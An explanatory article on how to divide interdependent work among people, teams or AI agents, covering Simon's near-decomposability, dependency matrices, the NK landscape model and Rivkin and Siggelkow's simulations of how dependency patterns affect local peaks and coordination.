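# Dividing interdependent work: near-decomposability, modularity and the mirroring of tasks in organizations and AI agent teams

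## Interdependent tasks, partitions and performance landscapes

Dividing interdependent work means assigning the parts of a large job to different people, teams, firms or computer programs when those parts affect one another. Few large jobs can be split into independent parts, so whoever divides the work must choose which connections to keep within a team and which to leave between teams. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon gave the subject its modern form in 1962, when he argued that complex systems tend to be nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within their subsystems are much stronger than those between them. Engineers later developed matrices for charting the connections in a design, and in the 1990s management researchers borrowed a simulation model from evolutionary biology to compare ways of organizing a search for good solutions. Developers who split a job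 among several AI agents now face the same problem.

### Tasks and the dependencies between them

A task is a piece of work with its own result. Doing it involves several decisions, each a choice among options. A dependency is a relation between two tasks or decisions in which changing one may require changing the other, or alters the other's value. In *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) reviewed more than 200 articles and favour a definition based only on value, in which two tasks are interdependent if the value of doing each depends on whether someone also does the other.

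In 1967 the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence, a classification organization researchers still use. In the first, people work separately and pool their results at the end. In the second, one person's output is the next person's input. In the third, each person's output feeds the other's work. Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994) describes common causes of dependency, including two activities that need the same limited resource, one activity that produces what another uses, and activities that must happen at the same time. The paper defines coordination as managing dependencies and applies this definition to both people and computer systems, though it notes that motives and emotions matter far more among people.

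Building a small website for booking a village hall, for example, involves six tasks: the database tables that store bookings (Tables), the server code that accepts or refuses a booking (Rules), the format in which server and browser exchange data (Messages), the page that shows free dates (Calendar), the page where visitors enter personal details (Form), and the fonts, colours and layout that the two pages share (Style). A dependency matrix is a square table that lists the same items down the side and across the top. A mark in row i, column j means that item i depends on item j.

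| | Tables | Rules | Messages | Calendar | Form | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | – | x | | | | |
| Rules | x | – | | | | |
| Messages | x | x | – | | | |
| Calendar | | | x | – | | x |
| Form | | | x | x | – | x |
| Style | | | | x | x | – |

The row for Form lists what the form depends on: the message format, the shared style, and the calendar, which passes on the date the visitor has picked. The column for Messages lists what a change in the message format may disturb, namely Calendar and Form. Tables and Rules depend on each other. A new rule requiring a deposit for evening events needs somewhere to store the deposit, and the rules can check only what the tables hold. The matrix has marks in 11 of 30 possible places.

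The same object goes by several names. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007), in *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, call it an influence matrix and equate it with the engineers' design structure matrix, or DSM. If the choice of engine power affects the best design for a car's brakes, they put a mark in the row for the brakes and the column for the engine. Many engineers use the opposite layout, with an element's inputs in its column. The tutorial *Reading a DSM* covers both conventions. They carry the same information, but a reader who confuses them will mistake causes for effects.

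### Two ways to divide the same job

Suppose two programmers share the work on the booking site. A partition assigns every task to exactly one unit. The units here are the two programmers, but a unit can also be a team, a department, a firm or an AI agent. A dependency between tasks assigned to different units is a cut dependency.

The programmers could divide the job by layer. One takes everything on the server (Tables, Rules, Messages) and the other everything in the browser (Calendar, Form, Style). This partition cuts two dependencies, those of Calendar and Form on Messages. Or they could divide it by feature, so that one programmer builds what a visitor needs to see free dates (Tables, Messages, Calendar) and the other what a visitor needs to make a booking (Rules, Form, Style). That sounds just as sensible, and each programmer again has three tasks, but the line now cuts seven of the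 11 dependencies:

- Tables on Rules, and Rules on Tables
- Messages on Rules
- Calendar on Style, and Style on Calendar
- Form on Messages, and Form on Calendar

The division by layer does better because it follows the modules in the work. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) uses the economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's definition of a module as a group of elements with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest. In the matrix, nine of the 12 possible places within the server and browser groups are marked, compared with two of the 18 between the groups. Modules affect one another through an interface, which is a set of agreed rules. On the booking site, the interface is the message format. As long as that format stays fixed, the server programmer can rebuild the tables without disturbing the browser side.

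Counting cuts is a crude measure because it gives every dependency the same weight. A mismatch between Tables and Rules could let two parties book the hall for the same evening, while a mismatch between Calendar and Style might produce an ugly page. Engineers sometimes replace the marks with numbers that show how strong each dependency is. A good partition of six tasks is easy to find by eye, but for matrices with a hundred rows, engineers have procedures for ordering and grouping the tasks.

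### Payoffs and landscapes: the NK model

A matrix shows where dependencies are but not how they affect the quality of the result. Researchers in this field mostly study that effect with the NK model, which comes from evolutionary biology. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) examines how a population can improve through single mutations when the effect of one gene depends on others. *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) brought the approach into organization research, with a firm's choices in place of genes.

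The model has N decisions, each with two options, 0 and 1. A configuration d is a list of N such settings. Decision i makes a contribution C_i to the result, and the size of C_i depends on the setting of decision i and on the settings of the decisions that influence it, which are those with a mark in row i of the matrix. In the original version every decision has exactly K such influences. A computer draws a number at random between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, for every combination of the settings that matter to C_i, and then keeps these numbers fixed. The payoff of the whole configuration is the average contribution:

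P(d) = (1/N) × (C_1 + C_2 + … + C_N)

If each task on the booking site were a single binary decision, Form would need 16 random numbers (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) because it has three influences, and Tables would need four because it has one. The six decisions would need 48 numbers in total, which would determine the payoffs of all 64 configurations.

Two decisions are enough to show how the model behaves. The first is whether Tables stores a booking as whole-hour slots (0) or as exact start and end times (1). The second is whether Rules checks for a clash by looking up a slot (0) or by comparing times for overlap (1). Each decision affects the other's contribution, so N = 2 and K = 1. The contributions below are invented, whereas the model would draw them at random.

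| Tables | Rules | C_1 (Tables) | C_2 (Rules) | Payoff P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

Local search means trying a change to one decision, keeping it if the payoff rises, and repeating this until no single change helps. It represents people who cannot survey all the possibilities at once and so improve what they already have. If a programmer starts from 00 (slots and slot lookup, worth 0.60), either change alone lowers the payoff. Changing both would raise it to 0.80, but local search changes only one decision at a time. The configuration 00 is therefore a local peak, meaning that no single change improves it. The configuration 11 is also a local peak, and it is the global peak, the best configuration of all. From 01 or 10, the outcome depends on which change the programmer tries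 first. This is why, in Levinthal's model, an organization's initial form has a lasting effect on its final form.

In a performance landscape, configurations are places on a map and payoffs are heights. A landscape with more local peaks is more rugged, and ruggedness grows with the number of dependencies. When K = 0 there is only one peak, because the searcher can set each decision to its better option without regard to the rest. With dependencies, a change may improve a decision's own contribution but reduce the contributions of others, which Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, describes as conflicting constraints.

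At the opposite extreme, every decision depends on every other (K = N − 1). Changing one decision then replaces all the contributions with new random numbers, so the payoffs of neighbouring configurations are unrelated. A configuration is a local peak if its payoff is higher than those of its N neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). With 2^N configurations, the expected number of local peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). For two decisions that is 4/3, so about one random landscape in three has two peaks, like the one in the table. For 12 decisions it is about 315, and Rivkin and Siggelkow counted 315.1 on average in their simulations. Real systems seem to lie much nearer the smooth end. The design structure matrices Rivkin and Siggelkow collected from an engineering website had between 13 and 111 elements, with an average of 1.4 to 6.8 influences on each. The booking site, with 11 marks for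 six tasks, has an average of 1.8.

The model simplifies a good deal. Every decision has equal weight, and a small change in one can move the contributions that depend on it to any value between 0 and 1, a more abrupt effect than in most real work. Its results are therefore better evidence for ranking two ways of organizing than for estimating how much a particular firm would gain.

### What a partition changes

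So far a single programmer has made both decisions and judged them by the total payoff. Under the division by feature, different people decide Tables and Rules. Rivkin and Siggelkow model this situation with a firm that splits its decisions between two managers. In each period, both managers look for a change that would raise their own department's contributions, assuming the other department will stay as it is. Both then make the best change they found.

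Suppose the two programmers of the booking site behave this way and start from the global peak, 11. The programmer in charge of Tables returns to hourly slots because this raises C_1 from 0.7 to 0.8. But the change also lowers C_2 from 0.9 to 0.1, and the payoff falls to 0.45. The programmer in charge of Rules then goes back to slot lookup, which raises C_2 to 0.6. Neither now has a reason to change anything, so the site stays at 00 with a payoff of 0.60. With these numbers, the divided search ends at 00 from all four starting points, even though each programmer makes only changes that look like improvements.

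A coordinator can prevent some of this. In another of Rivkin and Siggelkow's firms, the managers send their proposals to a chief executive, who compares the possible combinations by the whole firm's payoff. At 11, the executive would reject the return to hourly slots. But the executive chooses only among combinations of the managers' proposals. At 01, the Tables programmer wants no change and the Rules programmer proposes slot lookup, so the executive picks 00 and never considers 11.

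A partition determines who makes each decision, and usually also what each unit sees and the standard it uses to judge a change. It does not change the dependencies, so all four rows of the payoff table are the same whether one programmer or two do the work. Raveendran and colleagues likewise write that a dependency between tasks can exist regardless of who performs them. They add that managers can also redesign the tasks, for instance so that workers no longer need each other's output. This changes the matrix itself, whereas moving a task to another unit changes only which marks in it fall between units. Older research assumed that the work and its technology fixed the dependencies. Raveendran and colleagues consider that assumption sound for a time when managers knew the structure of the work in advance, but too rigid for much work today.

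The programmers could have drawn their matrix before they started, but on larger projects some dependencies are hidden, meaning that whoever drew the partition did not know of them. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote a 2001 press account of Intel's Itanium processor, on which as many as 500 people worked in separate groups, each responsible for a piece of the chip. When the project's leaders first fitted the pieces together, in mid-1996, the design was too large to manufacture economically. The groups shared the chip's area, and their pieces kept growing as engineers refined them. A new manufacturing process solved that problem but delayed the project by a few months. Engineers then began to speed up slow signals inside individual modules and found that their changes upset the timing of signals elsewhere, so one change could force several hundred other people to revise their work.

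The mirroring hypothesis is one well-known answer to the question of how closely a partition must follow the dependencies in the work and how much harm a mismatch does. It holds that the ties between the people who do the work tend to correspond to the dependencies between its parts, and some of its proponents add that they should. Avoiding cut dependencies cannot be the only aim. Putting every task in a single unit cuts none of them, but it prevents several units from working in parallel, and working in parallel is a large part of the reason to divide a job.

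## Near-decomposability: why weakly linked parts can be handled separately

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave two reasons why cutting dependencies between parts often does little harm. Complex things form much faster from parts that are stable on their own, and weakly linked parts behave almost independently for a while.

### The two watchmakers

Simon made the point about stable parts with a parable. Tempus and Hora both build watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora puts together subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only the subassembly he is working on. For each watch, he completes 111 assemblies of ten pieces: 100 small ones,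 ten larger ones and the watch itself.

Let p be the probability that a call comes while a watchmaker is adding a part. Adding the kth part successfully takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, and before every attempt the previous k − 1 parts must be in place. If S_k is the expected number of additions needed to reach k parts, then

S_k = (S_(k−1) + 1) / (1 − p), with S_0 = 0

For an assembly of n parts this works out as

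S_n = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

With Simon's value of p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions to finish one watch. Hora needs about 10.6 additions for each assembly of ten, or about 1,170 for all 111 assemblies in a watch, so he works nearly 2,000 times as fast.

Simon's own figure was about 4,000, which he reached by combining three ratios. Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies per watch, but Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts against five) and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a guide for an engineering course at MIT, reports Nancy Lynch's observation that the calculation is wrong, and traces the error to the 20. The 100 is right for Tempus, because he almost never finishes an attempt. Hora loses five parts when a call interrupts him, but he completes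 nine attempts out of ten, and a completed attempt takes ten additions, so his average attempt takes about 9.6. Simon's calculation in effect uses five, which makes Hora look almost twice as fast as he is.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. At p = 0.001, Tempus needs about 1,720 additions and Hora about 1,116, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. With no calls, Tempus is faster, because he needs 1,000 additions and Hora needs 1,110. Subassemblies add work, so they save work overall only where unfinished work is likely to be lost.

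### Heat in four rooms

Simon's other reason rests on a mathematical result in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961). He illustrated it with a building that has thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures even out within each room in hours but take days to even out across the building.

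Four rooms are enough to show the effect. A1 and A2 share a thin wall, as do B1 and B2. Thick walls separate A1 from B1 and A2 from B2. In each time step, a room's temperature moves towards its neighbours' temperatures by 0.2 of the difference across the thin wall and 0.005 of the difference across the thick wall. Each row of the matrix below lists the weights for calculating one room's next temperature from the four current ones.

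| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.795 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.795 | 0 | 0.005 |
| B1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.795 | 0.2 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.795 |

The large entries lie in two square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is small or zero. A matrix with this form is nearly decomposable. If the rooms start at 28, 20, 18 and 14 degrees, their temperatures develop as follows:

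| Step | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.00 | 20.00 | 18.00 | 14.00 |
| 1 | 26.35 | 21.57 | 17.25 | 14.83 |
| 5 | 24.11 | 23.50 | 16.36 | 16.03 |
| 10 | 23.64 | 23.59 | 16.40 | 16.37 |
| 69 | 22.00 | 22.00 | 18.00 | 18.00 |
| 300 | 20.20 | 20.20 | 19.80 | 19.80 |

At each step, the temperature difference within a pair shrinks to about 0.6 of its size, so it halves in about 1.4 steps. The difference between the two pairs' averages shrinks to 0.99 of its size and takes about 69 steps to halve. By step 10, the rooms in each pair are within 0.05 degrees of each other, while the pairs are still more than seven degrees apart. From then on, one thermometer per pair is enough. Its next reading depends only on its current reading and the other pair's average, because each average moves towards the other by 0.005 of the gap per step.

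Someone who had never seen the floor plan could work out the pairs from the temperatures at step 10. In *Stochastic Data Clustering*, Meyer and Wessell (2010) use this idea to group data. They turn a table of similarities between items into a matrix of this kind, run the process, and group the items whose values stay close together. They add that no fixed threshold marks a matrix as nearly decomposable, so one can only compare it with other matrices or with other ways of dividing the same one.

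### The short run and the long run

Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, state the 1961 theorem for a Markov chain, a system that jumps at random between states with fixed probabilities. Let x(t) be the row of probabilities of being in each state at time t, and let P be the matrix of jump probabilities, so that x(t+1) = x(t)P. Divide the states into two groups. P then has blocks P_11 and P_22 for jumps within the groups, and two further blocks for jumps between them. Compare P with a matrix in which the groups are completely separate. For any error ε that one is willing to accept, there is a small number δ and a time T such that, if the two matrices differ by no more than δ, three things hold:

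- Up to time T, each group behaves as if it were alone. The probabilities x_1(0)P_11^t and x_2(0)P_22^t, which leave out all jumps between groups, are within ε of the true ones.
- At all times, the total probability in each group is within ε of the value given by a small model with one variable per group.
- After time T, the probabilities inside each group follow a fixed pattern, scaled by the group's total, again to within ε.

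The theorem also covers more than two groups, and linear systems in general, including heat exchange. In the four-room example, the fixed pattern is that the two rooms in each pair have the same temperature.

Someone who looks after pair A can therefore ignore pair B for a limited time. After that, they need to know only B's average temperature. A forecast for pair A that left out the thick walls would keep its average at 24 degrees forever. That forecast is wrong by 0.04 degrees after one step, about 0.4 after ten and two after 69, and the error keeps growing towards four degrees because all four rooms end at 20. The weak links hardly affect the first few steps, but they determine each pair's final temperature. The chip area that the Itanium groups shared was a link of this sort.

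Whether a link between groups counts as weak depends on how quickly differences inside the groups even out. Suppose the thin walls passed only 0.01 of the difference per step. Differences within pairs would then take about 34 steps to halve, and the difference between pairs would take 69. The links between the pairs would be as weak as before, but there would be no long period in which each pair had settled while the two pairs remained far apart. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) accordingly expressed the accuracy of the approximation in terms of both the coupling between groups and the properties of the groups themselves.

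Yu and colleagues consider the theorem's conditions demanding. Every group must settle internally before leakage between groups matters, so one slow group can spoil the approximation for the whole system. Each element must also belong to exactly one group. They see little reason to expect large, varied networks to meet these conditions on their own, and they propose a measure that judges one group at a time and lets groups overlap. They show how much the choice of group matters with a model power grid made of three copies of a smaller grid and a few extra connections between them. When they replaced one copy with a single averaged element, the simulated behaviour of the rest of the grid stayed close to the original. When they replaced an arbitrary connected part of the grid instead, the simulated behaviour was far from the original.

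Simon thought that organizations are nearly decomposable too. Most employees deal mainly with a few superiors, subordinates and associates, so departmental boundaries act much like the walls of the building. He allowed for exceptions outside organizations, such as consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of an economy. *Complex systems* (2011) adds labour unions and business lobbies, which influence the state and other systems without being contained in any one of them. A task that most other tasks depend on is hard to place for the same reason, because whichever group it is assigned to, strong dependencies will cross that group's boundary.

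The analogy between heat flow and organizations is weakest where effects are out of proportion to their causes. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's 1962 essay, called the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic" because, he argued, the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict in any general way. Heat flow between the four rooms is always proportional to the temperature difference, whereas in design work a small change to one part can force a complete revision of another.

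### Does evolution favour nearly decomposable systems?

Simon used the watchmakers to explain why nature contains so many hierarchies, or systems made of subsystems that contain their own subsystems. A complex form takes far less time to arise from simple elements if there are stable intermediate forms. He argued that, of all possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that have had time to evolve. He did not take the numbers seriously as estimates for biology and expected specialists to raise many objections.

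Simon applied the same reasoning to problem solving. A safe with ten dials of 100 positions each has 100^10 combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly needs 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct position, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 attempts. Partial results that a person can recognize as progress help with problem solving in the same way that stable subassemblies help Hora.

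In *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, Watson and Pollack object that none of these examples shows how near-decomposability would speed up evolution. The watchmakers do not search, because both already know how the parts fit together. The burglar does search, but the dials are completely independent, so the lock is fully decomposable, not nearly decomposable. The rooms are weakly linked, but nothing in the example corresponds to fitness, the standard by which natural selection favours one form over another.

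The paper then changes the safe so that several positions on each dial click, but only one is correct. The burglar can no longer identify the correct setting of each dial separately, but the clicks still narrow the search. With two clicking positions per dial, the burglar can find them all by listening to at most 1,000 positions, which leaves 2^10, or 1,024, combinations to try.

Watson and Pollack also show that sparse links can have large effects. Their example scores strings of 0s and 1s for agreement. In a string of four digits, split into two pairs, each digit earns one point, each pair of equal digits earns two more, and four equal digits earn another four. The strings 0000 and 1111 score 12, and 0011 scores eight. Changing any one digit of 0011 lowers the score to six, so 0011 is a local peak. Whoever controls the first pair can rule out 01 and 10 without knowing anything about the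 second pair, but the choice between 00 and 11 depends entirely on the second pair. For longer strings built on the same plan, search by mutation alone can take time that grows exponentially with length. Evolution that exchanges whole, already adapted modules between lineages can succeed in polynomial time, though only under certain assumptions.

In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (2002), Simon proposed that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others under ordinary mutation, crossover (the mixing of two parents' genes) and selection, and that this is why all multicelled organisms seem to be nearly decomposable. Watson and Pollack's results suggest a condition on this claim. A system with many links within its modules and few between them can still improve slowly by small steps if those few links determine which version of a module is best. Counting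 or weighing links in a matrix cannot rule this out. Later simulations of firms, which build on Simon's argument, therefore include both search and payoffs.

Other explanations of modularity do not involve stable intermediate forms. *Evolution of Modularity* describes simulations of evolving circuits in which the goal changed every 20 generations. These circuits reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits with a fixed goal. On this account, modules arise when an organism's subgoals keep varying, while constant goals produce tangled designs. Human designers may also use hierarchy to delegate decisions, as Saltzer points out with the example of internet addresses. Whoever controls "edu" can hand over the naming of everything under "mit.edu" to people at MIT, who can then choose names without checking with anyone else. The naming system does not need stable subassemblies,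 because nobody has to reassemble it after interruptions.

### Do people notice only the hierarchies?

Simon himself raised another objection, that hierarchies may seem common because people have trouble seeing anything else. To understand a complex system that was not hierarchical, people would have to follow the interactions of its elementary parts in detail, which would exceed human memory and powers of calculation. Such systems might exist and largely escape notice. Simon declined to settle whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical or see it as hierarchical because they miss the parts that are not. He wrote that his evolutionary argument was a reason to think the first explanation was "at least half the truth".

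Saltzer's guide lists some systems that may have escaped in this way. Meteorologists model the weather as a hierarchy, but Saltzer says they do so because it makes the model workable, not because it describes the weather well. Saltzer also counts the worldwide network of who knows whom as non-hierarchical, whereas Simon thought a chart of who talks to whom would show clear clusters within clusters. Both descriptions could be true of the same network, since dense clusters can still have many ties between them.

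The objection weakens the presumption that an unfamiliar job will meet the theorem's conditions, but the theorem still holds for any system that meets them, however rare such systems are. Simon's remarks on outlines show how a planner could be misled. An outline can show the relations among the main parts of a thing and the relations inside each part. It has no place for a relation between a detail of one part and a detail of another, and Simon observed that such information is likely to be lost. A plan that lists a project's components and the tasks under each is an outline in this sense. If each component goes to a different team, the dependencies the plan leaves out are those between one team's tasks and another's.

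## How the pattern of dependencies shapes the number of local peaks

In the NK model, K sets how many other decisions influence each decision on average, but not which ones. With 12 decisions and K = 2, the dependency matrix has 24 marks in 132 free cells, and there are about 10^26 ways to place them. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007) compared many placements with the same total number of dependencies and found that the average number of local peaks varied nearly fortyfold. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) recounts that early users of the model believed placement hardly mattered. Stuart Kauffman, the biologist who introduced the model, had compared a much narrower range of placements. He saw almost no difference in the length of local searches between genes that depend on their neighbours and genes that depend on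 randomly chosen others.

### Ten patterns with equally many dependencies

Rivkin and Siggelkow took ten patterns from research on networks, firms and product designs. For each pattern and level of K, they generated 200 landscapes with 12 decisions and counted the local peaks. For most patterns they also ran local searches from all 4,096 configurations, on 50 landscapes each, and recorded how many ended at the global peak.

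| Pattern | Arrangement of the dependencies | Peaks, K = 2 | Peaks, K = 5 | Searches reaching the global peak, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | A few decisions influence all the others | 3.4 | 18.8 | 56.4% |
| Hierarchical | Decisions have ranks, and the top few influence everything below them | 4.9 | 64.3 | 42.2% |
| Power law | Most decisions influence few others, and a few influence many | 10.5 | 56.3 | 35.1% |
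| Random | Each decision depends on K others picked at random | 10.7 | 60.8 | 29.4% |
| Preferential attachment | The more decisions one already influences, the likelier it is to gain another | 12.8 | 57.7 | 27.5% |
| Small-world | Decisions depend mostly on neighbours, with a few distant links | 11–14 | 61–69 | – |
| Local | Each decision depends on its nearest neighbours in a ring | 14.0 | 71.7 | 24.2% |
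| Block-diagonal | Decisions form separate groups, and all those in a group depend on one another | 14.9 | 82.9 | 28.9% |
| Diagonal | Decisions have ranks, and each can influence only those below it, at random | 20.1 | 114.4 | 19.8% |
| Dependent | A few decisions depend on all the others | 129.0 | 242.0 | 3.3% |

Adding dependencies increased the number of peaks in every pattern, but the pattern could matter more than the number of dependencies. The dependent pattern averaged 55.4 peaks with 12 dependencies (K = 1), while the centralized pattern averaged 32.2 with 72 (K = 6). Kauffman's two placements correspond to the local and random patterns, which have similar numbers of peaks in the table, so his conclusion was reasonable for the cases he had tried.

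The table below lists which decisions influence each decision in three of the patterns at K = 2. These are the marked columns in that decision's row of the matrix.

| Decision | Centralized | Block-diagonal | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | None |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | None |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | None |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | None |
| 5 | 1, 2 | 4, 6 | None |
| 6 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | None |
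| 7 | 1, 2 | 8, 9 | None |
| 8 | 1, 2 | 7, 9 | None |
| 9 | 1, 2 | 7, 8 | None |
| 10 | 1, 2 | 11, 12 | 11, 12 |
| 11 | 1, 2 | 10, 12 | All the others |
| 12 | 1, 2 | 10, 11 | All the others |

The dependent matrix is the centralized matrix with its rows and columns swapped and its decisions numbered in reverse. Reversing every dependency is therefore enough to turn the smoothest of the ten landscapes into the most rugged.

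### Why direction matters

In the centralized matrix, once decisions 1 and 2 are set, each of the other ten can take its better option without regard to the other nine. Each of the four settings of decisions 1 and 2 therefore has one best configuration, and the landscape has at most four peaks. The average is 3.4 because changing decision 1 or 2 alone sometimes improves one of these configurations, so that configuration is not a peak. Finding the global peak takes 44 evaluations, because each of the four settings requires one for a starting configuration and ten to test the remaining decisions one at a time.

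In the dependent matrix, the contribution of each of decisions 1 to 9 depends only on that decision. Alone, these contributions would form a smooth hill with a single peak. But changing any of the nine also replaces the contributions of decisions 11 and 12 with new random numbers. The change can move the payoff by at most 1/12 through the decision's own contribution, but by up to 2/12 through the other two. A configuration in which decisions 11 and 12 happen to have high contributions is therefore often a local peak, because almost any single change loses that advantage. Rivkin and Siggelkow compare the resulting landscape to the dimpled surface of a golf ball.

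A row with many marks also connects decisions that have no marks between them. If an item depends on two decisions, the best setting of one may change with the setting of the other. On the booking site, Messages and Style do not depend on each other, but Form depends on both. A layout with one box for the visitor's name suits a message format with one name field, and a layout with two boxes suits a format with two. In the dependent matrix, all 66 pairs of decisions can conflict in this way, compared with 21 pairs in the centralized matrix and 12 in the block-diagonal one. Someone dividing work therefore has to look for items that depend on several units, as well as direct dependencies between the units.

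Rivkin and Siggelkow tested how many local peaks a single sensitive decision can add. They started from a landscape with no dependencies, which has a single peak, and made one decision depend on all 11 others. The average number of peaks rose to 58. When each decision already depended on the next one in a chain, the same change raised the number from nine to only 39. A sensitive decision adds the most peaks when the other decisions' contributions are independent of one another.

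These cases suggested a rule for comparing matrices. Rivkin and Siggelkow generated 450 landscapes at K = 3, 50 for each pattern except small-world, and fitted a linear equation:

peaks = 27.4 − 4.0 × (number of decisions that influence no other) + 19.8 × (number of decisions that no other influences)

The two counts explained 89.3% of the variance in the number of peaks. The equation works better for ranking patterns than for predicting peak numbers. At K = 3, the centralized pattern has eight decisions that influence no others, and the equation gives it −4.6 peaks, while the simulated average was 6.2. Much of the fit also comes from the dependent pattern, which had about four times as many peaks as any other. Rivkin and Siggelkow suspect that two counts do so well because of an extreme feature of the NK model: changing a decision completely redraws the contribution of every decision it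 influences. If changes had milder effects, one might need to measure how concentrated the influences are.

They also generated 50 landscapes from each of two real design matrices. The matrix for a car's brake system has 13 elements with 3.8 influences each on average. The front piston's size influences seven other elements, while the booster's maximum stroke influences none. Its landscapes had 61.2 peaks on average, compared with 53.0 for random matrices with K = 4. The matrix for a Kodak cartridge development project has 14 tasks with 2.5 influences each on average, and its landscapes had 57.6 peaks, compared with 53.3 for random matrices with K = 3. The random matrices had slightly more dependencies, so the comparison probably understates the difference. Two matrices are limited evidence about design work in general, but neither suggests that real patterns produce fewer peaks than random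 ones.

### Many peaks in an easy problem

Local peaks trap a searcher who changes one decision at a time, but they need not trouble people who have divided the work well. Take 12 decisions in three independent blocks of four, so that K = 3. Each block has 16 configurations with unrelated payoffs, and therefore 16/5 = 3.2 local peaks on average. The whole configuration is at a local peak exactly when every block is at one of its own, so the averages multiply: 3.2 × 3.2 × 3.2 is about 32.8. Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulations gave 33.6. Hwang and colleagues give the general formula for equal, independent blocks, which in the notation used here is

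expected peaks = 2^N / (K + 2)^(N/(K + 1))

The blocks are easier to solve than random matrices with the same number of dependencies, even though they have more peaks than the roughly 23 of the random matrices. Three people can each take one block, try all 16 of its configurations and keep the best. Nothing outside a block affects its contributions, so the best configurations of the three blocks together form the global peak. This takes 3 × 16 = 48 evaluations, whereas trying every configuration of the whole takes 4,096. If the three people work at the same time, they finish in the time it takes to evaluate 16.

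The saving requires each person to search a whole block, because three people who each stopped at the first local peak would do no better than a single local searcher. The work must also be divided to match the blocks, which people cannot do if they do not know where the blocks are.

Rivkin and Siggelkow also compared simulated firms that could change one decision at a time with firms that could change one or two. At K = 2, the broader search gained 0.023 of the global peak's payoff on centralized landscapes and 0.068 on dependent ones. The gain was generally larger on landscapes with more peaks, but it was 0.057 on block-diagonal landscapes, which had 14.9 peaks, and only 0.039 on diagonal ones, which had 20.1. A likely reason is that the blocks are small. Changing one or two decisions in a block of three can reach six of its seven other configurations.

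### Two managers, with and without a chief executive

The pattern also affects whether a divided firm needs a coordinator. Rivkin and Siggelkow simulated their two-manager firm with and without the chief executive, giving decisions 1 to 6 to one manager and 7 to 12 to the other. They measured the difference in payoff after 300 periods, averaged over 1,000 landscapes of each type.

At K = 2, the firm with the executive did better by 0.7% of the global peak's payoff under the random pattern, but the firm without one did better by 3.2% under the dependent pattern. The number of dependencies cut by the line between the managers cannot explain this reversal, because it is similar in both patterns. The line cuts 12 of the 24 dependencies in the dependent matrix and about 13 on average in a random one.

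Rivkin and Siggelkow's explanation is that a firm with an executive stays at a poor peak once it gets there, because the executive never approves a fall in the firm's payoff. Managers who act alone sometimes lower the payoff by accident, which can move the firm off a poor peak. These accidents help more where poor peaks are more common. Even with the random pattern, the firm without an executive did better when K was 4 or higher. Across all patterns and levels of K, its advantage correlated with the number of peaks at 0.915.

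In the dependent matrix, none of the first manager's six contributions depends on another decision, so a manager who acts alone sets each decision to its better option. An executive blocks some of these changes because they would disturb decisions 11 and 12. In the block-diagonal pattern at K = 2, by contrast, the line between the managers falls between two blocks, so no dependencies cross it. The executive has nothing to correct, and the two firms differed by less than 0.1%.

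The differences are small, and the simulated firms are not penalized for performing poorly while they search. The simulations show that the pattern of dependencies can reverse the ranking of two ways of organizing, but not that real firms should do without coordinators when a few decisions depend on everything else.

### Later mathematical results

Mathematicians and physicists have since confirmed that the pattern matters and explained some of the differences. Hwang and colleagues study a "star" pattern identical to the centralized one. The number of peaks in this pattern approaches 2^K, or four for K = 2, as the number of decisions grows. For blocks, neighbours in a ring and random placement, the number of peaks grows exponentially with the number of decisions. When K is large, it grows faster for blocks and neighbours than for random placement.

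Buzas and Dinitz (2013), in *An analysis of NK and generalized NK landscapes*, rewrite the NK payoff as a sum of separate effects and interactions, and find that the number of terms in the sum correlates with the number of peaks. For 12 decisions and K = 2, Hwang and colleagues' formulas give 29 terms for blocks, 49 for neighbours in a ring, and about 61 for random placement. Across these three patterns, the number of peaks falls as the number of terms rises. The star pattern is an exception, because it has 44 terms but far fewer peaks than the other three.

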